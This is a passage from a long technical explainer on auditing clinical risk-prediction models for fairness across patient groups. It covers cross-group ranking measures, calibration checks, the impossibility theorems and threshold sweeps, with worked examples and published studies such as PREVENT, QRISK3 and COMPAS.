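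The PREVENT equation for heart attack and stroke, tested by sex, ranks women with events as well as men with events. The paper reports cross-group values of 0.79 for men with events ranked ahead of women who stayed well for longer, and 0.70 for women with events ranked ahead of men who stayed well for longer. It infers that women could wait behind men for preventive care, although it calls the disparity fairly small. But against women who stayed well for longer, the index was 0.80 for women with events and 0.79 for men with events. Against men who stayed well for longer, it was 0.70 for both. The cross-group gap arises because men who stay well are harder to tell apart from people who have events.

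### One value per group, and the PREVENT equation

Four groups produce 16 of these values and 72 possible differences. To reduce the number, *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, the statistical term for telling patients with and without the outcome apart. Within-group discrimination is how well a model ranks a group's members against each other, and group-level discrimination is how well it ranks them against the whole population. The paper's group-level AUROC is the share of pairs ranked in the right order, among all pairs in which at least one patient belongs to the group. The paper defines a group-level concordance index in the same way.

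Researchers tested PREVENT on the health records of 166,088 US patients, 1.8% of whom had a heart attack, stroke or similar event over an average follow-up of about seven years.

| Group | Concordance index, within group | Concordance index, group level | AUROC, within group | AUROC, group level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.789 |
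| Asian | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.785 |
| Public insurance | 0.683 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.825 |

PREVENT ranked patients about equally well within each racial and ethnic group, but the group-level values differed more between these groups. Wang, Hong and colleagues conclude that the usual analysis hides disparities. The gap in concordance between privately and publicly insured patients was 0.104 within groups and 0.186 at group level.

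However, the two group-level measures contradict each other. In every row, one is above its within-group value and the other is below. The model appears to serve Asian and Hispanic patients best by one measure and worst by the other. With so few events, nearly every pair in either calculation consists of one patient who had an event and one who didn't, so the two measures ought to agree closely, as they do within groups. The paper doesn't explain the reversal, but it is so regular that it looks more like a difference in how the calculations pair patients than a difference between the patients themselves. Until someone resolves it, we can't tell from the group-level figures which groups PREVENT ranks badly.

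The low within-group value for public insurance appears in both calculations, so it is more reliable, but it still may not come from a fault in the equation. Public insurance in the US includes Medicare, whose members are mostly 65 or over, and people of similar age and risk are harder to rank. Similarly, if the 460 lowest-risk patients in group A never came to the clinic, the group's AUROC would drop from 0.81 to 0.74, even though every remaining score would be as accurate as before.

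Another limitation of the group-level measure is that it counts a pair with one patient from A and one from B towards both groups, whichever patient has the outcome. In the worked example, the group-level AUROC is 0.78 for both groups, so the disadvantage is hidden again. Wang, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores direction and consider it simpler for that reason. Kallus and Zhou had already suggested a one-number version that keeps the direction. It compares a group's patients with the outcome against everyone without it, which gives the averages in the last column of the four-value table, 0.87 for group A and 0.70 for group B. This version is the better choice for an auditor who wants one number per group.

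### The case against cross-group ranking

Matos and colleagues rate these measures inadvisable. They argue that the measures are hard to interpret because they lack a clear motivation, enough detail for others to implement them, and thorough clinical validation. They cite Kallus and Zhou's measure as an example that was introduced with minimal justification.

Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues do not mention the review, but they answer part of its criticism. They justify comparing patients' order across groups by pointing to scarcity. When patients compete for places on a waiting list or in a referral queue, that order decides who gets care first, and the effect can be large, as with the 85 places in the example. They concede that cross-group order may matter less when everyone eligible can have the treatment, as with a cheap preventive service. Calibration, error rates at the threshold and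 clinical benefit may then matter more. They also supply an estimator that allows for patients who leave the study early, and prove that it converges on the right value. Wang, Hong and colleagues have published their code. Neither paper tests whether an audit based on these measures leads to better decisions about a model, so the complaint about validation still applies.

Interpretation is the harder problem. Kallus and Zhou themselves warn that when prevalence differs between groups, calling a cross-group gap unfair also assumes that patients from each group should face similar risks of misranking, even though the outcome is more common in one. Suppose that group B's low scores in the worked example are correct, so that about 37 of its 1,000 patients have the outcome instead of 100. Every patient in both groups now has the right probability, but the cross-group values are 0.92 and 0.60,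 almost the same as when the model underestimated group B's risk.

In the Framingham data, Kallus and Zhou also rescaled one group's scores until the cross-group values nearly matched, which left overall AUROC almost unchanged. If group B really were at lower risk, the same rescaling would make its patients' risk scores too high. An auditor can tell the two situations apart only by checking how many patients at each score go on to have the outcome.

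## Comparing predicted with observed risk in each group

To find out whether group B's low scores are correct, an auditor has to check their calibration. Van Calster and colleagues describe several levels of calibration, each stricter than the last. Three are practical to check in every group: the average prediction, the spread of the predictions, and the full curve of observed risk against predicted risk.

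### The average prediction

The scores in group A add up to 99 expected outcomes, and 100 patients had the outcome. The scores in group B add up to only 37, but 100 patients had the outcome there too. Group B's mean predicted risk is therefore 3.7%, while 10% of its patients had the outcome. The ratio of observed to expected outcomes is 1.0 in group A and 2.7 in group B. For both groups together it is 1.5, so a hospital that calculated only the combined ratio would see that the model underestimates risk, but not that almost all of the underestimation is in group B.

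A ratio of 1 is weak reassurance, because a model that gave every patient a score of 10% would achieve it in both groups if 10% of each group had the outcome. Errors in opposite directions also cancel. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, gives an example with 50 men and 50 women, whom a model scores at either 80% or 20%. Of the 50 people scored at 80%, 40 have the outcome, and of the 50 scored at 20%, 10 do, so the model is perfectly calibrated for the population as a whole. But the men scored at 80% have a true risk of 40%, and the women scored at 20% have a true risk of 60%. Comparing averages by sex reveals the problem, because the model predicts 16 outcomes in men, who have 8, and 34 in women, who have 42.

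### The spread of the predictions

The calibration slope measures whether scores are too extreme or too cautious. It comes from a logistic regression of the outcome on the score:

log(odds of the outcome) = a + b × log(odds implied by the score)

The calibration slope is b in the logistic regression log odds(outcome) = a + b × log odds(predicted risk), where the odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability. A slope of 1 means the predicted risks are spread correctly. If the slope is below 1, high predictions are too high and low predictions are too low, and if it is above 1, the predictions are too close together. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, had a slope of 0.93 in the validation data.

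The slope is 0.99 in group A and 1.12 in group B, so an auditor who looked only at slopes would see little wrong. The scores in group B have nearly the right spread but are too low. The calibration intercept, which is the value of a when b is fixed at 1, measures how far they are off. It is about 1.2 in group B, so the odds for every score should be about 3.2 times as high. This correction would change group B's scores of 1%, 2%, 7% and 18% to about 3%, 6%, 20% and 41%, close to the observed frequencies. The clinic's 10% threshold would then flag 250 patients in group B, the same number as in group A, and the gap in sensitivity would disappear.

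### Reading the curve for each group

A calibration curve plots the observed frequency of the outcome against the score. Perfect calibration puts it on the diagonal, and a curve above the diagonal means that the model underestimates risk. These are the points for the worked example:

| Score | Observed in group A | Observed in group B | Observed in both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no patients | 2.2% | 2.2% |
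| 2% | 2.2% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| 7% | 6.9% | 18.2% | 11.0% |
| 18% | 18.2% | 47.1% | 28.0% |
| 47% | 47.1% | no patients | 47.1% |

Group A's points lie on the diagonal and group B's lie far above it. The pooled curve runs between them and describes neither group.

Reading up from a score to the curve gives the risk at that score. At a score of 18%, the risk is 18% in group A and 47% in group B. Reading across from a risk to the curve gives the corresponding score. In group B, a true risk of 10% corresponds to a score of roughly 3%, if the curve is straight between the points.

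With real patients, hardly any two scores are identical, so analysts either sort patients into five or ten bins of equal size or fit a smooth curve. Both methods blur detail. When an outcome is rare, the top tenth of patients can have scores from 8% to 60%, a range that may contain every threshold the clinic would consider. A smooth curve avoids wide bins but can bend sharply where there are few patients, so it needs a confidence band and a plot of the number of patients in each group at each score. Van Calster and colleagues regard a calibration plot with confidence intervals as the key tool for assessing calibration, and they suggest separate plots for prespecified groups as one way to assess fairness. The older Hosmer–Lemeshow test is a poor substitute because it tends to miss errors in small groups and flag trivial ones in large groups.

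### Expected calibration error

Someone comparing twenty groups will want one number for each, and the usual choice is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts patients into bins by score and averages the distance between prediction and outcome:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of patients in the bin) × |observed frequency − mean score|

With one bin for each score, ECE is 0.001 in group A and 0.063 in group B. The error in group B is large relative to the 10% of the group that has the outcome.

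Like ABROCA, ECE does not show the direction of the error. A model that overestimated risk in group B by the same amount would also have an ECE of 0.063, but patients in that group would face unnecessary treatment instead of missed illness.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose another model gave group A's four risk bands scores of 2%, 7%, 23% and 37%. It would overestimate risk in the third band (observed risk 18%) and underestimate it in the top one (observed risk 47%). With ten bins, each ten percentage points wide, its ECE is 0.017. With five bins, each twenty points wide, the upper two bands share a bin, their errors cancel, and ECE falls to 0.001. Real differences are often smaller. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), which measured how well a language model's stated confidence matched its accuracy on exam questions, moving from 10 bins to 20 changed ECE by about 13%.

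The worst fault of ECE for comparing groups is that, like ABROCA, it tends to be higher in small groups. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this among several defects. Suppose every patient in a bin has a score and a true risk of exactly 10%. The observed frequency will typically differ from 10% by about 3.3 percentage points if the bin holds 50 patients, and by about 0.3 points if it holds 5,000. ECE takes the absolute values of these chance differences, so they all count as error, and a minority group can look worse calibrated only because it has fewer patients.

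Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, proposed a measure that subtracts an estimate of this bias. It uses as many bins as possible while keeping the curve steadily rising and at least ten patients in each bin. In their simulations, sample size affected it less than ECE and the other alternatives they tried. It doesn't show whether predicted risks are too high or too low, so the ratio of observed to expected outcomes should be reported with it.

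### Calibration near the decision threshold

Miscalibration changes a decision only when it moves a patient across the threshold. At a 10% threshold, the two lowest bands in group B, with 750 patients, would stay unflagged even with correct scores. The top band is flagged at its predicted risk of 18% and would also be flagged at its observed risk of 47%. Miscalibration therefore changes decisions only in the third band, where 165 patients score 7% but have an observed risk of 18%. Thirty of them have the outcome, which accounts for the whole difference between the 60 cases the model misses in group B and the 30 it misses in group A. However, the top band contributes more to ECE than the third band.

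Hoessly suggests two checks at a threshold. Patients above it should have an observed frequency higher than the threshold, and patients below it should have a lower one. A group that fails the first check would be better off if the clinic treated no one in it, and a group that fails the second would be better off if the clinic treated everyone. In Hoessly's example, with a threshold of 50%, the men fail the first check and the women fail the second. Passing both checks rules out little beyond the worst failures. Group B passes, with an observed frequency of 47% among flagged patients and 6.6% among the rest, because the many low-risk patients below the threshold dilute the 165 whom the model should have flagged.

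A narrower measure, threshold calibration error, covers only patients who score right at the threshold. It is the threshold minus their observed risk, read off the group's calibration curve. In group B, patients with a score of 10% would have an observed risk of about 26%, an error of −16 points. The clinic believes it starts treating everyone at a risk of 10%, but it would start treating group B at about 26%.

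### The pooled cohort equations

Researchers introduced this measure in 2022 to examine the pooled cohort equations, which US doctors used for statin decisions before PREVENT. Under the 2019 guideline, doctors were to consider a statin for patients with a ten-year risk above 7.5% and high-intensity treatment for those above 20%. Black women, White women, Black men and White men each had a separate equation, and calibration differed between these groups. A revised version of the equations had almost no average error, but its calibration at the two thresholds still varied between groups.

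The researchers used records of 25,619 people from six long-running heart studies to build three new versions. The first was an ordinary regression model, and the second was the same model with its scores recalibrated separately in each of the four groups. The third, the equalized odds version, was trained with a penalty for differences between groups in false positive rate and sensitivity at the two thresholds. The table shows the observed risk, across all groups, of people whose score was exactly at a threshold.

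| Version | Observed risk at a score of 7.5% | Observed risk at a score of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated by group | 7.6% | 20.0% |
| Equalized odds | 4.2% | 43.6% |

The equalized odds version brought error rates closer together. The standard deviation of the four groups' false positive rates at the 7.5% threshold fell from 0.094 to 0.054, and AUROC barely changed. But it did this by distorting the scores, so a doctor following the guideline would have offered statins to people with an actual risk of about 4% and held back high-intensity treatment until the actual risk was above 40%.

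Recalibration had the opposite effect. At 7.5% it brought every group closer to the guideline, but the spread in the share of missed cases nearly doubled, from 0.020 to 0.038. It was less successful at 20%, where the observed risk of Black men with that score went from about 17% to about 27%, so the model now underestimated their risk. The test set had only 2,562 people, few of them at high risk, and the confidence interval for the 27% figure included 20%, which would mean no error. The much larger distortion in the equalized odds version is harder to attribute to chance.

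The researchers concluded that models for such a guideline should prioritize calibration at the relevant thresholds, and that comparing error rates can mislead when treatment starts at a fixed risk. They acknowledge that this assumes the guideline's thresholds balance benefit and harm properly for every group.

### Three British models in UK Biobank

British family doctors use QRISK3 to estimate ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The related models QDiabetes and QStroke estimate ten-year risk of type 2 diabetes and stroke. *Algorithmic Fairness of QPrediction Cardiometabolic Risk Prediction Models* tested all three in UK Biobank, a study of 502,131 volunteers. After exclusions, the analysis covered 405,855 people for QRISK3, 458,700 for QDiabetes and 490,471 for QStroke.

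All three models overestimated risk. The share of missed cases and the specificity differed by more than a preset tolerance between ethnic groups and between levels of education, household income and neighbourhood deprivation, but differed little by immigration status. The ethnic differences for QDiabetes were in the opposite direction from those for QRISK3, so even closely related models need separate audits. The paper suggests that calibration may have been more consistent between groups because the models include ethnicity and deprivation as predictors, but it didn't test versions without them.

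The overestimation probably comes partly from the volunteers, who are healthier than the general population. Another UK Biobank analysis found that QRISK3 overestimated risk by up to 20%, mainly in older participants. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models* also found a tendency to overestimate risk when it tested QRISK3, PREVENT and the European model SCORE2 on the same cohort. This evidence therefore doesn't justify family doctors lowering their patients' scores. Comparisons between groups are safer, but only if volunteers from poor areas differ from their neighbours no more than volunteers from rich areas do.

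### Why equal predictive value and equal error rates conflict

The recalibrated statin model and the British models had fairly consistent calibration across groups but unequal error rates. This is mathematically likely whenever prevalence differs between groups.

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 60% and a positive predictive value of 50% in two groups of 1,000 patients. In the group with a prevalence of 10%, it catches 60 of 100 cases. Half of its alerts are false, so it raises 60 false alarms among the 900 patients without the outcome, a false positive rate of 6.7%. In the group with a prevalence of 20%, it catches 120 of 200 cases and raises 120 false alarms among 800 patients, a rate of 15%. The formula applied earlier to Adisa's readmission audit gives the false positive rate as the odds of the outcome, p/(1 − p) for a prevalence p, multiplied by factors that depend only on sensitivity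 and positive predictive value. Those factors are the same in both groups, so the false positive rates must differ by the ratio of the odds. For the false positive rates to be equal, the sensitivity or the positive predictive value would have to differ between the groups.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses the same formula to explain the dispute over COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be labelled high risk. The developer replied that high-risk labels were equally accurate for both groups. In the data, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended. With equal predictive value and equal sensitivity, this difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Sensitivity was also higher for Black defendants,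 which widened the gap.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that needs no threshold. Their three conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that patients with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and that patients without the outcome do too. A model can meet all three only if the groups have equal prevalence or the model predicts perfectly.

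The core of the argument is short. Let x be the average score of patients with the outcome and y the average score of patients without it. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of outcomes, so p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, and therefore

y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)

If a model is calibrated in two groups, and the average predicted risk is the same in both groups for patients with the outcome and for patients without it, the groups must have the same prevalence unless prediction is perfect. In group A, the average predicted risk is about 26% for patients with the outcome and about 8% for those without it. A calibrated group with a prevalence of 5% and the same average for patients with the outcome would have an average of about 4% for those without it. The conflict remains under a weaker form of calibration, because the argument requires only that the average predicted risk in each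 group equal its prevalence.

According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), earlier work has shown that any two of equal flag rates, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible when prevalence differs between groups.

### What the theorems leave open

Both groups in the worked example have a prevalence of 10%, so the theorems do not explain group B's missed cases. Correcting the odds gives the groups equal calibration and equal error rates. An auditor who finds a gap in error rates should therefore check prevalence and calibration before calling the gap unavoidable.

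A model can be calibrated in every group and rank patients equally well in each, even when prevalence differs between groups. Petersen and colleagues construct an example with prevalences of one third and two thirds, perfect calibration and identical ROC curves. The average scores of patients with the outcome still differ between the groups, as Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem requires, but Petersen and colleagues don't think a risk score should have to equalize these averages.

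A model can also have calibrated scores and equal error rates at one threshold. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that the theorems apply both requirements to the same output, either the score or the flag. They instead require calibration of the score and equal error rates for the flag. Suppose two groups have prevalences of 10% and 20%, and a rule flags 70% of patients with the outcome and 20% of those without it in both groups. The risk is 28% among flagged patients and 4% among unflagged patients in the first group, and 47% and 8.6% in the second. A model that reports these four risks as its scores is calibrated in both groups, and a common threshold of 10% reproduces the equal error rates.

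In the example, each group has only two possible scores, so a patient with a 60% risk may get the same score as one with a 15% risk. Reich and Vijaykumar give a method for finding the most accurate scores that meet both requirements, but those scores generally still discard information. Positive predictive values remain unequal. The solution is also specific to one threshold. At 5%, the rule fails because unflagged patients in the second group have a risk of 8.6% and should be flagged. Clinicians who choose different thresholds within a range would lose the promised equality between groups.

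Approximate equality is easier to reach. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality, and they found many models that nearly equalize sensitivity, false positive rate and positive predictive value despite moderate differences in prevalence. If the prevalences are again 10% and 20%, a model could keep every gap within five percentage points, with sensitivities of 60% and 55%, positive predictive values of 55% and 60%, and false positive rates of 5.5% and 9.2%.

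Whether that is good enough depends on the measure. Bell and colleagues suggest that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 points in false positive rate may be acceptable in some settings. In this example the gap is under four points, yet patients without the outcome in the second group get false alarms 1.7 times as often as those in the first. For a rare condition like sepsis, a ten-point gap would add almost a hundred false alarms per thousand patients in one group, because nearly all patients are free of the condition.

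## Comparing errors and alerts over the range of thresholds

Reich and Vijaykumar's rule gives two groups equal error rates at a 10% threshold, but the equality disappears at 5%. In ordinary models, too, the gaps between groups depend on the threshold. If clinicians can reasonably choose different thresholds, an audit should compare the groups at all of them. The procedure is a threshold sweep, and it has four steps:

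1. Fix the threshold range before looking at any results by group.
2. Compute the sensitivity, false positive rate, positive predictive value and flag rate of each group at each threshold in the range.
3. Plot each measure against the threshold, with one line for each group.
4. Mark the thresholds at which a gap opens, closes or changes sign.

### Fixing the threshold range

Guidelines sometimes supply the range. The 2026 US cholesterol guideline uses 3% and 5%, and its predecessor used 7.5%, so a range of 3% to 7.5% would cover old and new practice. Extending the range a little beyond the current thresholds is worthwhile, because even widely accepted thresholds change. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) recall in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* that US heart associations lowered the threshold for preventing cardiovascular disease in 2013, and another US guideline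 body then raised it.

A guideline's threshold is also specific to the model it was written for. The International Lung Screening Trial invites people back for another scan after three months if the Brock model, a regression equation, puts the risk that a lung nodule is cancerous at 6% or more. Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025) applied the same threshold to two deep learning models in *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*. Among scans with cancer from White participants, Venkadesh21 flagged 89% and Sybil flagged 59%.

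If no guideline gives a range of thresholds, an auditor can ask clinicians for the lowest and highest number of false positives it would be sensible to accept to find one true case. Accepting N false positives per true case corresponds to a threshold of 1/(1 + N), so answers of 4 and 19 give a range from 20% down to 5%. Wynants and colleagues suggest that a very cautious person might go as low as 1% for ovarian surgery. The upper end rarely exceeds 50%, because most people consider a missed serious illness worse than an unnecessary intervention.

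Estimates of the costs of error can also produce a range. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, Wynants and colleagues measured cost as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe harm. They put it at 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a detected one and 5 for unnecessary surgery on a benign tumour. Detecting a cancer therefore saves 80, and the threshold is

t = cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + benefit of a true positive) = 5 ÷ (5 + 80) = 6%

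If unnecessary surgery harmed 10% of patients instead of 5%, the threshold would be 11%. Few hospitals know these harms precisely, so it makes sense to calculate the threshold for the lowest and highest plausible harms and sweep the range between those two thresholds.

For an alert already in use, the thresholds hospitals have chosen are a practical guide to the range to compare. Across the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases with Epic's model ranged from 14 to 37.

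Auditors should fix the range of thresholds in advance rather than derive it from the test data. The threshold that minimized the number of misclassified patients for ADNEX was 31%, far from the 6% implied by the relative harms of missed cancers and false alarms, and another sample could give a different figure. ADNEX caught 98% of cancers at a threshold of 6%, 93% at 20% and 76% at 50%, which is why Wynants and colleagues write that there is no such thing as "the" sensitivity of a risk model. Fixing the range in advance also stops an auditor from ending it, perhaps without meaning to, just where a gap between groups starts to look bad.

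### The sweep on the worked example

Suppose the clinicians' answers give a range from 5% to 20%. The example scores take only a few values, so three thresholds are enough to show every change within that range.

| Threshold | Group | Flag rate | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A | 54% | 90% | 50% | 17% |
| 5% | B | 25% | 70% | 20% | 28% |
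| 10% | A | 25% | 70% | 20% | 28% |
| 10% | B | 8.5% | 40% | 5% | 47% |
| 20% | A | 8.5% | 40% | 5% | 47% |
| 20% | B | 0% | 0% | 0% | no alerts |

As the threshold rises, the sensitivity gap doubles from 20 to 40 points, while the gap in false positive rate shrinks from 30 points to 15 and then 5. At the 20% threshold, the model flags nobody in group B, so it misses all 100 of the group's cases. An auditor who compared only false positive rates at that threshold would see a 5-point gap and might pass the model where it serves group B worst.

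Outside the range, the sensitivity gap first appears at thresholds just above 1% and disappears above 47%, where the model flags nobody in either group. A clinic would have no reason to use a threshold that high, so it is not reassuring that the gap disappears there.

Across the range, the gap between the groups keeps the same sign on all four measures but changes sign on balanced accuracy. At a 5% threshold, balanced accuracy is 70% in group A and 75% in group B; at 10%, it is 75% in group A and 67.5% in group B. The lines cross at 7%, the score at which the model stops flagging group A's second band and group B's third. Balanced accuracy therefore can't support a general statement about which group the model serves better.

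With real patient data, an auditor would compute the measures at thresholds about one percentage point apart, add any thresholds named in guidelines, and report how many patients in each group had the outcome. At high thresholds, a group may have only a few alerts, which makes its positive predictive value unstable, or none, which makes it undefined.

### Why not use ROC curves?

An ROC curve covers all thresholds but doesn't show which ones produce each point, so it can't replace the sweep. Groups A and B share a curve, but no single threshold puts both at the point with a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 20%. Group A reaches that point at thresholds above 7% and up to 18%, and group B at thresholds above 2% and up to 7%.

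In *ROC curves and classification plots for clinical prediction models*, Verbakel, Steyerberg and colleagues (2018) argue that most published ROC curves contain little useful information and should at least display the thresholds. Labelling the points with their thresholds, as *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* recommends, would reveal the problem in the example, because "10%" would appear at two places on the same curve. With five groups and ten thresholds, though, the labels would be hard to read.

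Van Calster and colleagues describe a clearer alternative, the classification plot, which puts the threshold on the horizontal axis and one or more measures on the vertical axis. A clinician can find the threshold in use and read each group's sensitivity above it. The horizontal distance between the lines shows how far apart the groups' thresholds would need to be to give the same sensitivity. Group B's sensitivity falls to 40% once the threshold passes 7%, while group A's stays at 70% until 18%, so the clinic would need a much lower threshold in group B to catch the same share of cases.

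### Why the two gaps can move in opposite directions

The opposite movement of the sensitivity gap and the false positive gap follows from simple counting. Suppose the model scores every patient in group B lower, by an amount d, than an equally ill patient in group A. At a threshold t, it flags patients in group A from a score of t upwards, but it flags patients in group B only if the equivalent patient in group A would score at least t + d. The model therefore treats the groups differently only for patients whose score in group A would lie between those two values:

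sensitivity gap at t = share of patients with the outcome whose group A score is at least t but below t + d

false positive gap at t = share of patients without the outcome whose group A score is at least t but below t + d

In the worked example, the shift is one risk band instead of a fixed amount, but the gaps are calculated the same way. At a 10% threshold, the shift affects the third band, which contains 30 of the 100 patients with the outcome and 135 of the 900 without it. The sensitivity gap is therefore 30 points and the false positive rate gap is 15 points. At a 20% threshold, the shift affects the top band, which contains 40 of the 100 and 45 of the 900, so the gaps are 40 and 5 points. Patients without the outcome mostly have low scores, so the false positive rate gap is largest at low thresholds. Patients with the outcome tend to score higher, so the sensitivity gap peaks at a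 higher threshold.

*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) reports an extreme version from a task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person, with people grouped by the first letter of their names. As the threshold rises, the false positive gap approaches zero while the gap in missed matches approaches 100 points. However, the paper describes the gap in missed matches as low and stable in one place and as rising sharply in another. The results illustrate how thresholds can affect gaps but are not evidence about patients.

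The lung cancer study by Gaur and colleagues does use clinical data. They tested three models on 5,911 CT scans from 3,492 participants in a US screening trial. For each model they used the threshold that caught 90% of cancers overall, the threshold that correctly cleared 90% of cancer-free scans, and the trial's 6%. These are the results for Venkadesh21, which estimates the risk that a nodule is cancerous:

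| Threshold | Sensitivity, White | Sensitivity, Black | Gap | False positive rate, White | False positive rate, Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | 90% | 82% | 8 points | 34% | 27% | 7 points |
| 6% | 89% | 75% | 14 points | 31% | 24% | 7 points |
| 22.2% | 69% | 39% | 30 points | 10% | 7% | 3 points |

The pattern resembles the worked example, with Black participants corresponding to group B. They had fewer false alarms and more missed cancers than White participants at every threshold, and the gap in missed cancers grew as the threshold rose. The AUROC was 0.89 for White and 0.82 for Black participants, a difference that was not statistically significant.

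Only 28 of the scans with cancer came from Black participants, and some participants may have had more than one of these scans. The model flagged 23 of the 28 at the lowest threshold, 21 at 6% and 11 at the highest, 22.2%. The two groups' confidence intervals overlapped at the two lower thresholds but not at 22.2%, where the interval for Black participants ended at 59% and the one for White participants began at 65%. The evidence that the model flagged a smaller share of scans with cancer from Black participants is therefore stronger than the evidence that this gap widens as the threshold rises.

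In the same study, one gap changed sign as the threshold rose. The sensitivity of PanCan2b, a version of the Brock model, was 2 points lower for participants who had not finished high school than for the others at a threshold of 1.5%, but 11 points higher at 6% and 2 points higher at 16.5%. The participants who had not finished high school had only 41 scans with cancer, so the sign change is probably noise. A sign change is worth trying to explain only if the gaps on both sides of the crossing are large compared with their confidence intervals.

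### Thresholds set by capacity

A hospital with enough nurses to follow up 5% of its patients will choose the 5% with the highest scores, so the threshold is the lowest score among them. The auditor should therefore vary the percentage of patients flagged, for instance from 2% to 10%, rather than the score threshold, to cover weeks with more or fewer staff.

In the worked example, there are places for 5% of the 2,000 patients, or 100 people. The first 85 places go to the 85 patients in group A's top band. The remaining 15 go to patients with a score of 18%, of whom 165 are in group A and 85 in group B. If the hospital picks among them at random, group A gets about 95 places in total and group B about 5. The selected patients then include 42 of the 100 cases in group A and 2 of the 100 in group B. With 200 places, these figures rise to 54 and 18.

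This is hard to see in the hospital-wide figure. With accurate scores, the two top bands would tie, each group would get about 50 places, and the alerts would catch about 24 cases in each. The total would be 47 cases instead of 44. The low scores in group B mean the alerts catch only three fewer cases overall, but they move almost all the benefit to group A.

A capacity threshold also depends on the mix of patients. In a hospital with three group B patients for every group A patient, fewer group A patients would compete for flags, and the same model with the same 5% capacity would flag 11% of the cases in group B instead of 2%. An audit at one hospital is therefore a poor guide to another with a different mix, even if both use the same model and flag rate.

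*KAISEN* recommends that audits of sepsis alerts compare missed cases at a fixed alarm rate. It argues that a missed case is the more dangerous error, since each hour of delay before effective treatment in septic shock is associated with about a 7.6% lower survival rate, while false alarms tire staff until they ignore true ones. But the alarm rate can be fixed in two ways. If it is fixed for the whole hospital, all patients share one threshold, and the comparison shows what group B actually experiences. If the auditor instead fixes the same alarm rate within each group, say 25%, sensitivity is 70% in both groups of the worked example and the problem no longer shows, even though the hospital doesn't use those separate thresholds.

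### Emergency admissions: similar ranking, different prevalence

Both groups in the worked example have the same prevalence. When prevalence differs, as it often does between real groups, a sweep over thresholds will usually show gaps even if nothing is wrong with the scores.

Şakiroğlu and Çolak (2026), in *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, built a model that estimates, two hours after a patient arrives in an emergency department, whether the hospital will admit them. They used records from a Boston hospital and tested the model on 77,481 visits by patients from a later period than those it had learned from. At a threshold of 34.9% for everyone, the results by age were:

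| | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of admission | 31% | 56% |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Flag rate | 45% | 68% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 87% |
| False positive rate | 32% | 44% |
| Positive predictive value | 52% | 72% |

The model ranked patients equally well in both age groups, but sensitivity and false positive rate were each about 12 percentage points higher in the older group. Older patients more often had the features that raise the score, whether or not the hospital admitted them. Sensitivity and false positive rate each differed by less than 2 percentage points between women and men, whose admission rates were 38% and 43%.

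Şakiroğlu and Çolak also tried a separate threshold for each age group, 27.1% for younger patients and 48.4% for older ones, which cut the gaps to between 2 and 3 points. If the scores are accurate, the model would, strangely, flag a 40-year-old with a 30% chance of admission but not a 70-year-old with a 45% chance. If the scores are too low for younger patients, as they are for group B, correcting them would be better than using separate thresholds. A calibration curve for each age group would show which is true, but Şakiroğlu and Çolak give calibration curves and slopes only for all patients together.

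Their choice of threshold is another weakness. They used the one with the highest F1 in the training data, though they acknowledge that F1 doesn't reflect the different consequences of sending a sick patient home and flagging a healthier one. They suggest that a hospital should choose a threshold to suit its bed capacity and its tolerance for missed patients. At a 20% threshold, the model would catch 92% of admissions and wrongly flag 56% of the patients who went home, but they don't give those rates by age. Some of those flags may also have been right, because the outcome is what doctors decided, and some patients sent home may have needed a bed.

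Prevalence does not always explain the direction of a gap. In *Assessing sex-based fairness across patient-level prediction models*, Markus compared women and men over a range of thresholds on two tasks, using Dutch primary care records. AUROC differed by less than 0.02 between the sexes on each task. For 30-day hospital readmission, women had a lower prevalence than men (9.8% against 12.2%) and, as that would suggest, a lower sensitivity and false positive rate. For dementia within five years, women also had a lower prevalence (2.1% against 2.5%), but their sensitivity and false positive rate were both higher.

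If the dementia scores were accurate for both sexes, women would have a lower average score, and it would be a little surprising for the model to flag more of them. The model may flag more women because it overestimates their risk. Markus concludes that measures of ranking and calibration are not enough to detect such differences. However, the study's only calibration measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome. It is a weak test of calibration because it also depends on ranking and is usually lower when the outcome is rarer. A calibration curve for each sex might have shown the difference without a comparison over many thresholds.

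### The chest radiograph debate

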